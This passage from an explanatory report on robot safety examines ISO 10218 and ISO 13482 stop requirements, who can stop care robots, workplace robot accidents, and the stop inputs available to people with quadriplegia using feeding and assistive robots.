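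People are also tempted to use easily reached emergency stops for ordinary purposes, such as stopping work at the end of a shift. The 2025 edition adds a safety function for the normal stop, partly to reduce this misuse, according to IBF Solutions. A normal stop should also disturb the work less, since it should not make a gripper drop its load.

### How reliable each function has to be

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required nearly every safety-related control function to meet performance level d with a category 3 structure. Category 3 means a single fault must not disable the function. Designers usually achieve this with two channels, so that one still works if the other fails. The new edition sets a performance level for each function.

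The table lists the main levels and the maximum rate of dangerous failures that ISO 13849-1 allows for each. IBF Solutions reports the levels for the first four functions as the published defaults in Part 2. The others come from Nelson Shea's account of the draft Part 1.

| Safety function | Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Protective stop | d | Fewer than 1 |
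| Enabling function | d | Fewer than 1 |
| Reduced speed | d | Fewer than 1 |
| Emergency stop | c | Fewer than 3 |
| Start and restart interlocks | b | Fewer than 10 |
| Single point of control, reset, normal stop | a | Fewer than 100 |

A function at the limit for level d would fail dangerously about once in 114 years of continuous running, and one at the limit for level c about once in 38 years. A dangerous failure means the function would not work when somebody needed it, so a person gets hurt only if the failure and the emergency coincide.

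The emergency stop has a lower performance level than the protective stop, even though it overrides everything else. This makes sense in a factory, where a robot's protective stop may act many times a day and people walk up to the machine trusting it to work. The emergency stop is for cases that the safeguards miss, and level c is also the minimum that ISO 13850 sets for emergency stops in general. The argument is weaker where no fence or sensor protects people first and they have to depend on the button.

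Some engineers had disliked the old rule for a different reason. An article in ELE Times argues that in complex equipment, design mistakes are a greater concern than parts that fail at random. A second channel with the same mistake offers little protection. The article adds that modern electronics can be far more reliable than the mechanical parts they replace and detect more of their own faults.

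The new edition reflects part of this argument. Functions at level d no longer need category 3 if they have fewer than 0.443 dangerous failures per million hours, or about one in 258 years. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview from a maker of control systems, discusses whether robots will now get single-channel safety functions. Nelson Shea thinks the required figure is difficult to reach with a single channel, so two channels will probably remain common.

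Universal Robots' *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit* says that Part 1 now requires more than twenty safety functions, where the 2011 edition required just a few. Several of the functions with low levels are newly listed, so the change is not a general lowering of standards, although the emergency stop's required performance level fell from d to c.

A robot maker may not use a risk assessment to justify going below the levels in Part 1, but an integrator may replace the default level in Part 2 with one determined by a more thorough risk assessment. That level can be higher or lower than the default, so an integrator who expects workers to rely heavily on the button could still build it to level d.

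There is little evidence yet on whether the lower level makes a difference. Nelson Shea showed German accident insurance figures for 2011 to 2018, when the number of robots grew greatly. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least three days ranged from 72 to 170 a year, with no more than two deaths in any year, and the totals did not rise with the number of robots. That is a good record, but those robots worked under the old requirements.

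### Class I and Class II robots

The previous edition made the same demands of a small desktop arm as of one that can lift a car body. The 2025 edition of Part 1 separates out the weakest robots as Class I. To qualify, a robot must meet three limits at once:

- its moving parts weigh less than 10 kg
- it can exert less than 50 newtons
- it can move no faster than 250 mm per second

Every other robot belongs to Class II, including one whose maker has simply not tested it for Class I.

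The limits apply to what the robot could do with all its limiting functions switched off. An arm that can move at a metre per second does not qualify, even if its software holds it to 200 mm per second. Software can fail or somebody can change the setting, whereas a motor too weak to do much harm stays weak. IBF Solutions expects the vast majority of industrial robots to fall into Class II, which will include many that people think of as small and harmless.

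Class I robots have much lighter requirements. Their safety functions usually need only level b, and their pendants need no enabling device. But The Robot Report lists a hardwired emergency stop button among the requirements for both classes.

Class I describes the robot before anyone has put a tool on it. A Class I robot can still injure somebody if it pushes a needle or a fork with 50 newtons of force.

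### Why "collaborative robot" has gone

The same problem explains a change of vocabulary. Manufacturers have long sold light, force-limited arms as "collaborative robots", or cobots, and buyers could easily take the name to mean that the arm was safe to stand next to. Neither part of the 2025 edition uses the term. The edition refers instead to collaborative applications, in which the robot and a person share a safeguarded space for at least part of the task.

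ISO's reason is that only the application built with a robot can be verified as collaborative, not the robot itself. The introduction to Part 2 contrasts a robot that handles a small hot metal bolt with one that handles a large box of paper tissues. The arm may be identical, but only the first application can burn somebody. Nelson Shea adds that there is no longer a collaborative mode or a "collaborative" speed either.

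An integrator has three recognised methods for letting people and a robot share a space, and they differ in who or what can stop the arm. In hand-guided control, the worker guiding the arm by hand can stop it. In speed and separation monitoring, a sensor slows or stops the robot as a person approaches. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person without stopping. A buyer cannot tell which method an arm uses from the label "cobot" alone.

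### Legal standing in Europe and the United States

ISO standards are voluntary, but they can carry legal weight in the European Union. The Machinery Directive sets general safety requirements, including one for emergency stops. A machine that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume it meets the requirements that the standard covers.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) gave both parts this status on 7 September 2026, about nineteen months after ISO published them. IBF Solutions says that a copyright dispute following a European Court of Justice ruling had put the listing in doubt.

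The listing ends on 20 January 2027, when a new Machinery Regulation replaces the Directive and the European Commission's decision repeals the whole list of standards. The 2025 edition will by then have been a harmonised standard under the Directive for about four and a half months. It needs a listing under the Regulation to give makers the same presumption after that date.

Wiley Industry News' *ANSI and A3 publish revised R15.06 industrial robot safety standard* (2025) reports that the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), a trade body, and the standards institute ANSI had published the US version by September 2025. A3's *Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (2025) presents both ISO parts in full as a national standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. It is also voluntary, but OSHA has no regulation written specifically for robots, so a company that ignores R15.06 may find it hard to show after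 an accident that it took reasonable care.

### Where the standard stops applying

ISO 10218 applies only in workplaces for working adults, which ISO interprets to include laboratories, warehouses and the pharmaceutical industry as well as factories. Part 2 adds that automating a laboratory does not count as healthcare. The standard can therefore cover a robot that sorts blood samples in a hospital, but not one that feeds patients there.

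The standard excludes healthcare, services to the public and the lifting of people, which covers many situations where a robot touches somebody for that person's benefit. It also excludes the hazards of a mobile base moving, even if the arm on top is an ordinary industrial one.

The exclusions are consistent with the rules, which rely on a person's physical abilities. A clear way out can replace a stop button only if the person can walk. An enabling device protects someone who can hold a switch lightly in its middle position and release it at will. The reset rules depend on someone standing outside the danger zone and looking in. An employer can select and train workers to meet these conditions. The maker of a care robot can still adopt these rules, and some would be sensible to adopt, but the presumption of conformity applies only within the standard's scope.

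## Who is given a stop device in personal care: ISO 13482

ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers robots that fetch things for people, support their movements or carry them, whatever the person's age or capability. It treats physical contact as a normal part of their work. In its guide to applying the standard, ISO/TR 23482-2 (2019), ISO calls it the first safety standard for service robots, which do useful work outside industrial automation.

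ISO 13482 excludes medical robots, and according to the guide, these include robots that compensate for a disability. The feeding arm may therefore fall outside the standard when it serves a man with quadriplegia, although it could fall within the standard if it served someone who can eat unaided. When a robot fits more than one category, the manufacturer chooses the category and the intended use.

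In a factory, the integrator decides where to put the stop buttons, and the employer trains the people who may need them. Nobody has either job in a private home. ISO 13482 places its requirements on the manufacturer and the supplier, so the manufacturer has to decide who gets a stop device without having met the people who will live with the robot.

### Operators, users and beneficiaries

ISO makes the operator responsible for starting, monitoring and stopping the robot, and for changing its program and settings. A user is the operator, the beneficiary, or both. The definition gives a beneficiary who is not the operator no means of stopping the robot.

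A user can be either the operator or the beneficiary, so if a rule requires that a user be able to stop the robot, a maker could comply by giving the control to the operator alone. The definition of a command device has the same ambiguity, since the device enables "the operator or a user" to control the robot. Suppose a woman directs a robot from her phone while it hands her father his tea. She is the operator, he is the beneficiary and her phone is the command device. This arrangement fits all three definitions even though he has no control of his own.

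It is also unclear who designates the operator. An employer can name a factory robot's operator in writing, but at home the operator may be whoever installed the app.

The standard's definitions alone do not determine what a maker must provide, and some of its requirements favour the father. When makers identify hazards, they must give particular consideration to differences in the knowledge, experience and physical condition of users and other exposed people. They must also take measures to protect every exposed person, whether or not that person operates the robot. But a maker could try to meet both requirements with weak motors, soft covers and good sensors, which might keep the father safe without giving him any way to stop the robot.

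The definitions in ISO 13482 allow a beneficiary to have no stop device, and whether he gets one depends largely on the maker's risk assessment. He might press a stop button by accident or when stopping is dangerous, but neither risk is a good reason to exclude beneficiaries in general. A maker can give him a button that stops the robot but cannot start any movement, and a robot that is dangerous to stop is also dangerous when its operator stops it.

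### Contact that the maker allows and the person does not want

ISO defines "allowed contact" as any touching of the robot that the manufacturer permits. "Unintended contact" is unplanned touching while the robot carries out its task. Neither definition mentions the wishes of the person being touched.

This leaves out an ordinary situation. Suppose a robot is designed to steady people by the elbow, and one morning the father does not want it to hold his. The maker permits the contact and the robot has planned it, so it is both allowed and intended. The force may be gentle and the movement correct. A sensor would detect no fault, because the only problem is that he objects.

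The guide tells makers to limit intended contact to a level that causes no pain or discomfort. That is stricter than the pain thresholds used for industrial robots, and discomfort depends partly on what the person feels. But a person may object to a touch that is comfortable, and he can refuse it only if the robot responds to a signal from him, such as a button press or a spoken command. A stop that only his daughter can use is a poor substitute, because she would first have to learn that he objects.

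### The rules on stopping and manual controls

Clause 6.2 of ISO 13482 covers robot stopping and clause 6.11 covers manual control devices. ISO sells the full text, and the free preview ends before both, in the clause on battery charging. To check what stop device a robot must have, a family has to buy the standard or take the maker's word for it. A consumer guide from BSI, the British standards body, is easier to obtain. It advises makers to mark all switches and controls clearly, which helps people who can reach them, and to make written information accessible to as many people as possible.

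The rest of the framework is public. ISO 13482 refers to ISO 13850 without a date, so the latest edition applies. The general emergency stop rules described earlier therefore apply unless ISO 13482 differs from them. ISO 13482 cites the 2009 edition of IEC 60204-1, the source of the stop categories, although IEC has since published a newer one.

According to ISO's guide, clause 6 also recommends a performance level for each safety function on typical robots, with different levels for the high-risk and low-risk groups within each robot type. These are guidelines, and the maker still has to work out the level for its own product. That level may be higher or lower than the recommended one, but a maker that chooses a lower level should have substantial reasons and document them.

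In the guide's example, the maker estimates a risk from much the same factors as in the OSHA method described earlier, plus the likelihood of the hazardous event. This gives a risk index from 1 to 6, where 5 and 6 mean high risk. The maker decides the highest acceptable index and normally justifies that choice.

The index can be higher when a person cannot get out of the way, even if the robot moves slowly. The guide warns that even identical robots can present different risks when different groups use them. A maker that expects frail customers should therefore assess the robot with them in mind, or say clearly that it is unsuitable for them.

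All of this concerns how reliable a stop must be, and none of it settles who should have it.

The guide also departs from factory practice on what the robot should do when someone comes close. The robot may reach a safe state, a condition in which it presents no impending hazard, by making a protective stop, adjusting its speed or steering around the person. Allowing it to keep moving makes sense in a home, where a robot that stopped whenever somebody walked past would be of little use. But a person who sees the robot keep moving may not be able to tell whether it has detected them, and anyone who is unsure should be able to make it stand still.

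According to the guide, makers usually develop a process for controlled engagement and disengagement in physical contact. Disengagement is close to release as described in the first section. Ideally, the father could ask for it directly when the robot is holding his elbow, instead of having to choose between an emergency stop and waiting for the robot to finish.

### Robots that serve, support or carry

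ISO 13482 focuses on three types of personal care robot and divides one of them by whether the robot is fastened to the body.

| Type | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile servant robot | Travels around to handle objects or exchange information | A robot that brings a drink on request |
| Physical assistant robot, fastened | Adds to the strength or abilities of the person wearing it | A non-medical exoskeleton |
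| Physical assistant robot, not fastened | Assists a person who holds it and can let go | A powered walking aid |
| Person carrier robot | Takes people to a destination | A self-balancing personal transporter |

The person in contact has very different chances of stopping each of them.

ISO's guide includes a worked example of a mobile servant robot that fetches and carries things for elderly people at home. It is 1.5 metres tall and weighs 150 kg, with one arm and a folding tray, and it works almost entirely on its own. A person can start a task by speaking, by pressing a button on a remote control such as a phone app, or by putting something on the tray or taking something off it.

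The tray makes it hard to say who the operator is. A visitor who takes a biscuit from it may send the robot back to the kitchen without realising she has given a command. She has started the robot, but nobody has designated her to start or stop it, and she may not know how to stop it.

The robot travels at up to 1 metre per second. If an alert person needs about a second to press a stop button after a surprise, it covers a metre before the stop signal is even sent, which may be all the free floor in a small kitchen. At that speed it has

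½ × 150 × 1² = 75 joules

of kinetic energy, about as much as a 7.6 kg weight that has fallen one metre. Sensors and speed limits therefore have to do most of the work here too. The maker places this robot in the high-risk group because it is neither small nor light.

Somebody being handed a drink could reach a stop button on the robot's body if the button faced them, but somebody in an armchair who sees the robot reversing towards a sleeping dog could not. A second button on the chair or on a wrist strap would cover that case. It could be designed only to stop the robot, so that nobody could start the robot by leaning on it.

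According to the guide, the manufacturer is fully responsible for the robot's autonomous actions, and a user who uses the robot as intended is not responsible for harm from its decisions. On that view, a manufacturer should not rely on an elderly person to press stop in time, although she should still be able to stop the robot.

In a note to its definition of physical assistant robots that are not fastened to the person, ISO explains that the person can freely hold or release the robot to control or stop the assistance. This is the only definition in the standard that gives the person in contact with the robot a way to stop it.

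Letting go of the handle has clear advantages over pressing a button. The person's hand is already in the right place, no one can carry the control off to another room, and a visitor needs no instructions. The handle resembles the enabling device on a factory pendant, but lacks the position that stops the robot when a hand clenches. An aid that stops only on release will keep assisting a frightened person who grips harder, so a handle that also stops the aid when squeezed hard would be safer.

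The note refers to stopping the assistance, which may not be the same as stopping the robot. A powered walking aid on a slope could keep rolling after its user lets go, unless it detects the release and brakes. The user may also need the aid's support to stay upright.

**Physical assistant robots that are fastened.** A person wearing an exoskeleton cannot let go of it, and it can keep pushing on their body until it stops or someone undoes the straps. The wearer therefore depends on a control they can use while wearing it. A wearer carrying a heavy box with the robot's help has to put the box down before pressing a button on the chest. Cutting the robot's power also has dangers.

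The wearer is usually both operator and beneficiary, but one of the guide's examples involves a second person, a patient being moved by a medical worker who wears an exoskeleton. The guide classes the exoskeleton as a physical assistant robot because it assists the worker, while a robot that transfers the patient by itself counts as a medical robot. The patient feels some of the exoskeleton's strength through the worker's arms without touching the exoskeleton. The patient can stop it only by telling the worker, which is probably good enough if the worker is listening and can stop the exoskeleton without dropping the patient.

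**Person carrier robots.** The rider of a small transporter normally steers it and is both its operator and its beneficiary. In what ISO calls semi-autonomous mode, the rider chooses the general direction while the robot keeps its balance and avoids obstacles.

Passengers in a larger carrier may have no such role. According to the guide, a driverless vehicle can count as a person carrier robot if it is limited to 20 km/h, although road vehicle rules apply on public roads. Its passengers are beneficiaries, and the operator might not be on board. At 20 km/h the vehicle travels about 5.6 metres per second, and nobody can safely get off. The case for a stop control inside the cabin is strong because passengers cannot use the one method available to someone holding a walking aid.

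### The revision

The 2014 edition was written for a small market. *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* (Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard, 2021) identified gaps in it for robots that work among the public and called for a new standard. The revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, will cover more of these robots. It applies to personal and commercial service robots but still excludes industrial and medical uses.

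In June 2026, ISO listed the revision as a final draft at stage 50.00, meaning ISO had registered it for formal approval but had not published it. The 2014 edition remains the standard to follow until the revision is published and replaces it.

The draft that ISO put to a vote between August and November 2024 shows where the revision is heading, although the final wording may differ. It has 124 pages, compared with 79 in the 2014 edition, and several of its new or more detailed headings relate to who can stop a robot.

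ISO 13482 has a separate clause on wearable robots. It covers, among other things, putting the robot on and taking it off, assistance that pushes a joint beyond its range, and robot movements that are not synchronized with the wearer's. A wearer will feel a knee being pushed too far well before an observer can see it, which is a good reason to put the stop within the wearer's reach.

Another section deals with moving the robot in an emergency. The 2014 edition has no main section on this in its clause on control systems. A stopped service robot may be lying on somebody or blocking a door, and at 150 kg it is too heavy for most people to lift. A way to push or drive it clear could then matter more than the stop button. Ideally the person underneath could move the robot this way, but a neighbour may have to do it.

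The draft also has sections on multiple command devices, wireless and detachable devices, and protection against unauthorised use. These aims can conflict. A password can sensibly keep a stranger from starting the robot, but if it also protects the stop control, a visitor who doesn't know it can't stop the robot when their hand is trapped. The factory rule that one station may start the robot while many people may stop it would avoid this problem, and should work in a home wherever stopping is safe.

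Performance levels seem likely to change from recommendations to requirements. The 2014 edition recommends levels for typical robots, whereas the draft has a normative annex of performance requirements, which a maker must meet to comply with the standard. Other annexes relate the draft to the EU's Machinery Directive and the new Machinery Regulation, so ISO and its European partners evidently intend it to support compliance with EU law.

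### Who writes the rules

IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) is an interview with Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. Lee argues that the people home humanoids will affect most are not systematically represented in the working groups behind the revision. He is especially concerned about older adults, who are often the main intended users of care robots.

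Lee argues that a committee has to assume some idea of a normal person. It takes somebody's way of walking as the baseline and somebody's view of risk as the standard for what is acceptable. He calls these value judgements as well as engineering ones, and says the committee can only choose whether to make them openly and inclusively. He also objects that the revision leaves the hardest problems to advisory language or future editions. In his view, it lacks binding criteria and test methods for hazards that arise as a person and a robot keep reacting to each other.

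The interview includes no reply from the committee. Under ISO's procedures, any national standards body with an interest in the subject has the right to be represented on the technical committee, and governmental and non-governmental organisations can take part in liaison with ISO. An organisation of older or disabled people could therefore seek a place through either route. It is harder to find out whether any has done so. BSI's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), the British edition, does not list the organisations on the UK committee that helped prepare the standard, but says that the list is available on request.

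A right to take part is also less useful to a small charity than to a robot maker that can pay an engineer to attend meetings for years.

The standard's history gives Lee some support. In 2014, ISO acknowledged that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data existed on pain or injury from impacts. It said that researchers were working on fuller figures for groups such as children, elderly people and pregnant women, and that a future edition would include them. In the meantime, it told makers in a footnote that if they used ISO 13855, which concerns how fast people approach machinery, they should consider whether its figures suit elderly people and children. No annex in the 2024 draft was devoted to such data.

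Lee does not discuss stop buttons, but his criticism applies to them. Engineers who can all stand up and walk away may find it natural to give the stop to "the operator" without asking who that will be, a question that someone who is lifted out of bed every morning would probably raise early on.

### China's proposed switch for emotions

On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) proposed nine mandatory national standards for humanoid robots, including one on ethics. Stan (2026) reports in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* that the ethics standard would apply to humanoids that serve the public or look after people at close quarters, including children and older people.

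The proposals are at an early stage. MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026) invites objections to the projects themselves from 3 to 9 December, so the requirements could change a good deal before they become binding.

The ethics standard would require a one-touch control that turns off the robot's emotional mode, meaning its simulated feelings and companionship. This control is easy to confuse with an emergency stop. Pressing it might end the affectionate conversation while the robot's arms stayed around the person. An emergency stop ends the movement but may leave the robot talking. A humanoid that hugs people would need both controls, and somebody in distress should not have to remember which is which.

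Users would also have to confirm any intimate physical contact in advance. Under ISO's definition, the manufacturer determines which contact is allowed, whereas this rule would also require the person's agreement. Its scope will depend largely on how "intimate" is defined, since washing and dressing somebody would qualify under any ordinary meaning of the word.

Consent in advance cannot replace a way to stop the robot. A woman may agree to have her back washed, then find after a minute that the water is too hot or that her shoulder hurts. The robot would still have her earlier confirmation on record and would carry on. She needs a way to withdraw her consent during the contact that is at least as easy to use as the confirmation was.

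Rules for a physical stop would fit better in the proposed standards on mechanical and electrical safety. Separate research guidelines from China's science ministry address stopping a robot more directly. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that they call for manual intervention and transfer of control, so that people can suspend, adjust or terminate a robot's operations when necessary. The ministry also asks developers of robots for children, elderly people and people with disabilities to guard against over-reliance and emotional manipulation. In Xinhua's account, the guidelines do not specify whether the person who can intervene must be the one the robot is touching.

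## People who cannot reach or work the stop

A stop button is useful only to someone who is awake, understands what it does and can reach it. Many of the people robots touch cannot use one, and the remedy depends on why.

A robot may pin an able-bodied worker a metre away from the stop button, where they can't reach it. A second button might help that worker, but someone who is paralysed from the neck down could use it only if they could work it with their head, mouth, eyes or voice.

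Other people can move well but may not use the stop in time. At a Moscow chess tournament in July 2022, a robot arm broke the finger of its seven-year-old opponent. News video shows the arm gripping his finger until several adults free him. A child of that age may know what a stop button is for and still not think of it while his finger hurts. Somebody with dementia may not connect the red button with the arm that is alarming them, or may press it because it is red. Fear can also stop people from using their hands. The dancer in the workshop described earlier drew in both arms as the robot came close, so neither hand would have been free to press a button. A person who is asleep or under anaesthetic cannot stop the robot at all. Documented accidents involving confused or sleeping people are scarce, probably because few of them have lived with a robot arm.

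### Pinned out of reach

The best records concern factory workers. On 21 July 1984, a die-cast operator entered the working area of a hydraulic robot, perhaps to clear scrap metal from the floor with an air gun. According to NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, the back of the robot pinned him against a steel safety pole, and the robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest. The colleague at the next machine could not see him, but went to look after hearing an air hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes. Other workers struggled with the robot's teach pendant, gave up, and fetched a second one from another robot. *Working with robots* (Etherton and Collins, 1990) puts the time from trapping to release at about 30 minutes. The man died five days later.

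An emergency stop would not have freed him, since the robot had already stalled. If someone had pressed it early enough, it might have kept the force from building up, but he was alone.

Etherton and Collins also describe a death in October 1986. A robot arm making a normal programmed move knocked a man with nine years' experience onto a conveyor and pressed down on his chest. His co-workers used a pendant to raise the arm, but too late to save him. The plant then strung a taut cord through the workstation. Pushing or pulling the cord stops the robot, which a pinned person might manage with an elbow. The plant also programmed the robot to cut its own drive power if a movement took longer than its allotted time, which works even if the person is unconscious and nobody else is around.

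Having the controls within reach does not always protect a worker. OSHA's *Accident Report Detail* records a 1994 death in which the worker was holding the robot's controls. He apparently set the robot moving by accident while bending over a wheel to check some settings, and it crushed him against the wheel. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, mention a worker who reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch when the wheel moved and ran over his hand.

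A co-worker cannot always help either. NIOSH's *Massachusetts Case Report 94MA021* describes a conveyor accident, but the same problem can arise with a robot. The conveyor had caught a man's arm up to the shoulder, and there was no emergency stop he could reach. The co-worker who heard him did not know how to turn the conveyor off and could not understand the man's instructions, which were in another language, so the co-worker had to leave to look for help. In Alabama in 2016, according to the trade magazine ISHN, three co-workers had gone into a robot station with a 20-year-old woman to clear a fault when the robot restarted and killed her. A co-worker may even start the robot. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock*, a trade blog post, describes a death in December 2024 after a co-worker reset a robot cell from the control panel, unaware that an 18-year-old was inside cleaning a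 sensor.

The larger studies do not report how often a colleague stops the robot. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths and sorted them by the type of robot, whether it was moving under its own power and whether somebody was maintaining it. Suresh and colleagues examined 1,076 injury claims and recorded whether the robot was mobile, collaborative, caged and powered. Neither study recorded who stopped the robot. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022 and recommended more structured and detailed narratives. Information about who stopped the robot would have to come from the narratives. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* lists 20 accidents from 2019 to 2024 under the keyword "robot", but gives each one only a short title, such as "Employee Is Killed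 When Crushed By Spot Welding Robot".

In the 1984 and 1986 cases, a colleague freed the pinned worker, but two deaths are too few to estimate a rate. They are also a biased sample, because fatality reports omit workers who stopped the robot in time.

The evidence for the best-known recent case is weaker than its headlines suggest. Ivanova (2023), in *A Tesla factory robot reportedly attacked a worker and left them bleeding*, relays an account by the news site The Information of an incident at Tesla's Texas factory in 2021. Two unnamed witnesses said that an engineer was working on three robots, unaware that one was still on, when it pinned him and drew blood from his back and arm. They said he got free after another worker pressed an emergency stop. Tesla filed an injury report with the county about a cut or open wound from a robot. The Independent's *Tesla engineer attacked by robot at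 company’s Giga Texas factory, report says* places that wound on his left hand. The county report documents the injury, but the claim that a colleague pressed the button comes from the two witnesses. Tesla did not respond to Fortune's questions.

### Feeding robots in use

Nanavati and colleagues first tested the University of Washington dinner-table robot on campus. Five people with motor impairments, and the man who later used the robot at home, each ate a meal with it in an office, conference room or cafeteria. They controlled it through a web page on a phone or tablet, two by touch, two with a stylus, one by voice and one with a mouth joystick. The researchers mounted the emergency stop for each person before the meal, and one researcher watched the software, ready to end the program.

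Over the six meals, the researchers stepped in physically 15 times and through the software nine times. Much of this was mundane, such as moving a plate, straightening the fork in the gripper or restarting code. Full-screen pop-ups on one participant's phone repeatedly got in the way of the web page. A pop-up could cover the pause control when the person needs it, which is a good reason to keep the emergency stop off the phone.

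During the five days at home, the man ate in his wheelchair on some days and in bed on others, so the researchers had to reposition the stop button for each meal. The button had to be within reach of his head, his mouth joystick was near his face, and his laptop or phone was usually in front of him. Together they left the arm so little room that he compared some of its movements to "threading a needle."

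The robot sometimes mistook reflections on his forehead for a face, and a caregiver once put a cap on him to prevent this. In bad light he did not want the arm approaching by itself, because it might come near his eyes. He solved this himself by adjusting the arm's resting position so that turning a single joint brought the fork to his mouth. He could then make the approach himself with one button on the web page. This probably did more for his safety than a better stop would have, because the arm's approach no longer depended on unreliable face detection.

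Some people cannot press a button, even one beside the head. For them, Gordon, Jenamani and colleagues (2024), in *An Adaptable, Safe, and Portable Robot-Assisted Feeding System*, have an experimenter sit beside the robot with a switch that cuts its power. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) describes a study in which eight people with motor impairments directed the robot from a tablet while an experimenter was always present with a stop button.

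The good safety record of feeding robots therefore comes from meals with a researcher in the room. Nanavati and colleagues eventually want to remove the researchers, partly because their presence changes how people use the robot. People who depended on the researcher's switch will then need a caregiver to hold it or another way to stop the robot.

A mechanical limit can provide some protection without anyone having to act. In *Design of a Breakaway Utensil Attachment for Enhanced Safety in Robot-Assisted Feeding*, Chang, Yow and colleagues (2025) made a 3D-printed holder with a slot that snaps at about 65 newtons, separating the utensil from the robot. That is still a lot of force for a mouth. Gordon and colleagues use a similar weak point when the robot puts food inside the mouth, and in practice it has never had to break.

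### Steering a robot around the house

People with quadriplegia have also tried the Stretch, a wheeled robot with one arm, for errands and personal tasks. For *Independence in the Home*, Padmanabha, Yang and colleagues (2023) spent seven days with Henry Evans, a 62-year-old man who has quadriplegia and cannot speak after a brainstem stroke. He steered the robot by turning and tilting his head, with a motion sensor attached to a chin strap. He chose the strap because it stayed in place during spasms. He could also click a computer mouse by bending his left thumb slightly, which switched the robot between modes for driving, moving the arm, moving the wrist and idling.

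Evans could stop all of the robot's motion by returning his head to within 10 degrees of its starting position in both directions. Beyond that, the robot moved faster the farther he turned his head, up to 35 degrees. The clicker would have made a worse stop because someone in trouble would have had to remember which click pattern to use. It used single, double, triple and long clicks, and the researchers changed the patterns twice during the week.

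In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, the muscle-signal study mentioned in the first section, a man with no movement or feeling below his injury wore a 128-electrode sleeve on each forearm. The study lasted 12 days, five for trying things out and seven with fixed settings. The sleeves picked up faint signals when he tried to make a gesture, and software turned the gestures into robot movements. He could use the robot to drink, open doors and wipe surfaces. Relaxing his arms ended the command, because the software treated any signal it could not clearly identify as rest.

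The software's design adds at least about a quarter of a second to the man's own reaction time when he wants to stop the arm. The software makes a new prediction every 40 milliseconds and issues a command when at least six of the last 11 agree, which takes about 240 to 440 milliseconds. When he relaxes after a steady gesture, roughly six new predictions have to arrive before the old ones lose their majority. The arm may also be moving faster by then, because it doubles its speed once a command has lasted more than three seconds.

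At best, the software classified 98% of gestures correctly. At that rate, if it applied to each prediction, the software would make an error about every two seconds, so the system uses a vote across predictions. Voting works well against scattered errors but poorly when many occur in a row, which can happen when the sleeve slips. The researchers typically had to retrain the software twice a day in sessions of more than four hours.

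### Other ways to signal a stop

Both home systems stop the robot when the person does nothing, much as an enabling device stops it when a programmer lets go. This makes sense for someone who may tire or lose the connection. But neither system has the enabling device's protection against clenching. A spasm can produce a muscle signal, and if Evans fell asleep while driving the robot and his head dropped forward, the sensor could register the movement as a command to drive.

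Letting a robot move only while a person holds a signal also suits only a robot that somebody is steering. A feeding arm that carries out a whole movement by itself needs a signal that interrupts it. The table compares the main candidates based on how the devices work, not on a side-by-side trial.

| Input | When it may miss a stop | When it may stop falsely | If the device fails |
|---|---|---|---|
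| Head switch | The head has slipped away from it | The head rolls against it | An unplugged switch looks the same as one nobody is pressing, unless the robot checks the connection |
| Sip-and-puff tube | The mouth is full or the tube has moved | The person coughs | A blocked tube gives no signal |
| Bite switch | There is food or a fork in the mouth | The jaw clenches | A broken switch may give no signal |
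| Gaze | The person is watching the robot | The eyes rest on the stop symbol | The robot can stop when the tracker loses the eyes |
| Head tilt | The head slumps or a spasm holds it | The head drifts back to rest | The robot can stop when data no longer arrive |
| Muscle signals | A spasm resembles a gesture | The muscles tire | The robot can stop when data no longer arrive |
| Voice | The room is loud or the person is chewing | Somebody on television says "stop" | The microphone hears nothing |

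A head switch, a puff or a bite can be very quick, because one small movement closes a contact or changes the pressure on a sensor. Gaze is slower. The eyes are always looking at something, so an eye tracker normally counts a look as a press only after it has lasted for a set time, often half a second or more. Also, a person with a fork coming towards them at the wrong angle will look at the fork, and would have to look away from it to stop the robot.

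Many of the remaining devices do not work while a person is eating. In the campus study, people who used voice control or a mouth joystick could not give commands while chewing or talking, and a sip-and-puff tube would have the same problem. Of the devices in the table, the head switch probably suits a feeding robot best, if the person can move their head reliably and someone puts the switch back in place whenever the person's position changes.

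The electronics can add more delay than the person does. *Development of a Feeding Assistive Robot* (2023) reports that its robot took an average of 1.03 seconds to respond to commands, on top of the user's own reaction time. The robot has both a "stop" command and an emergency power button.

### Why a spoken "stop" is hard to accept

Speech seems like the obvious way for someone who cannot use their hands to stop a robot, because everybody knows the word "stop" and saying it requires no reaching. In the muscle-signal study, the man could switch gesture control on and off by voice. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) mentions a test in which 11 older adults directed a feeding robot by speaking to a language model. *An Experimental Safety Response Mechanism for an Autonomous Moving Robot* includes a voice command in an emergency procedure for a factory robot.

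Pressing an ordinary emergency stop button forces its electrical contacts apart. A spoken stop has to pass through a microphone, a computer, a speech recogniser and often a wireless network, and the recogniser may not start processing the phrase until the speaker pauses. An engineer can estimate how often a switch wears out, but it is much harder to give an hourly failure rate for speech recognition software, because its success depends on who is speaking and on background noise.

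Some arithmetic shows the size of the gap. Suppose a button is at the limit for performance level c, with three dangerous failures per million hours. If somebody tests it daily, a fault stays hidden for 12 hours on average, so the chance that the button is dead when needed is

3 × 12 / 1,000,000, or about 1 in 28,000

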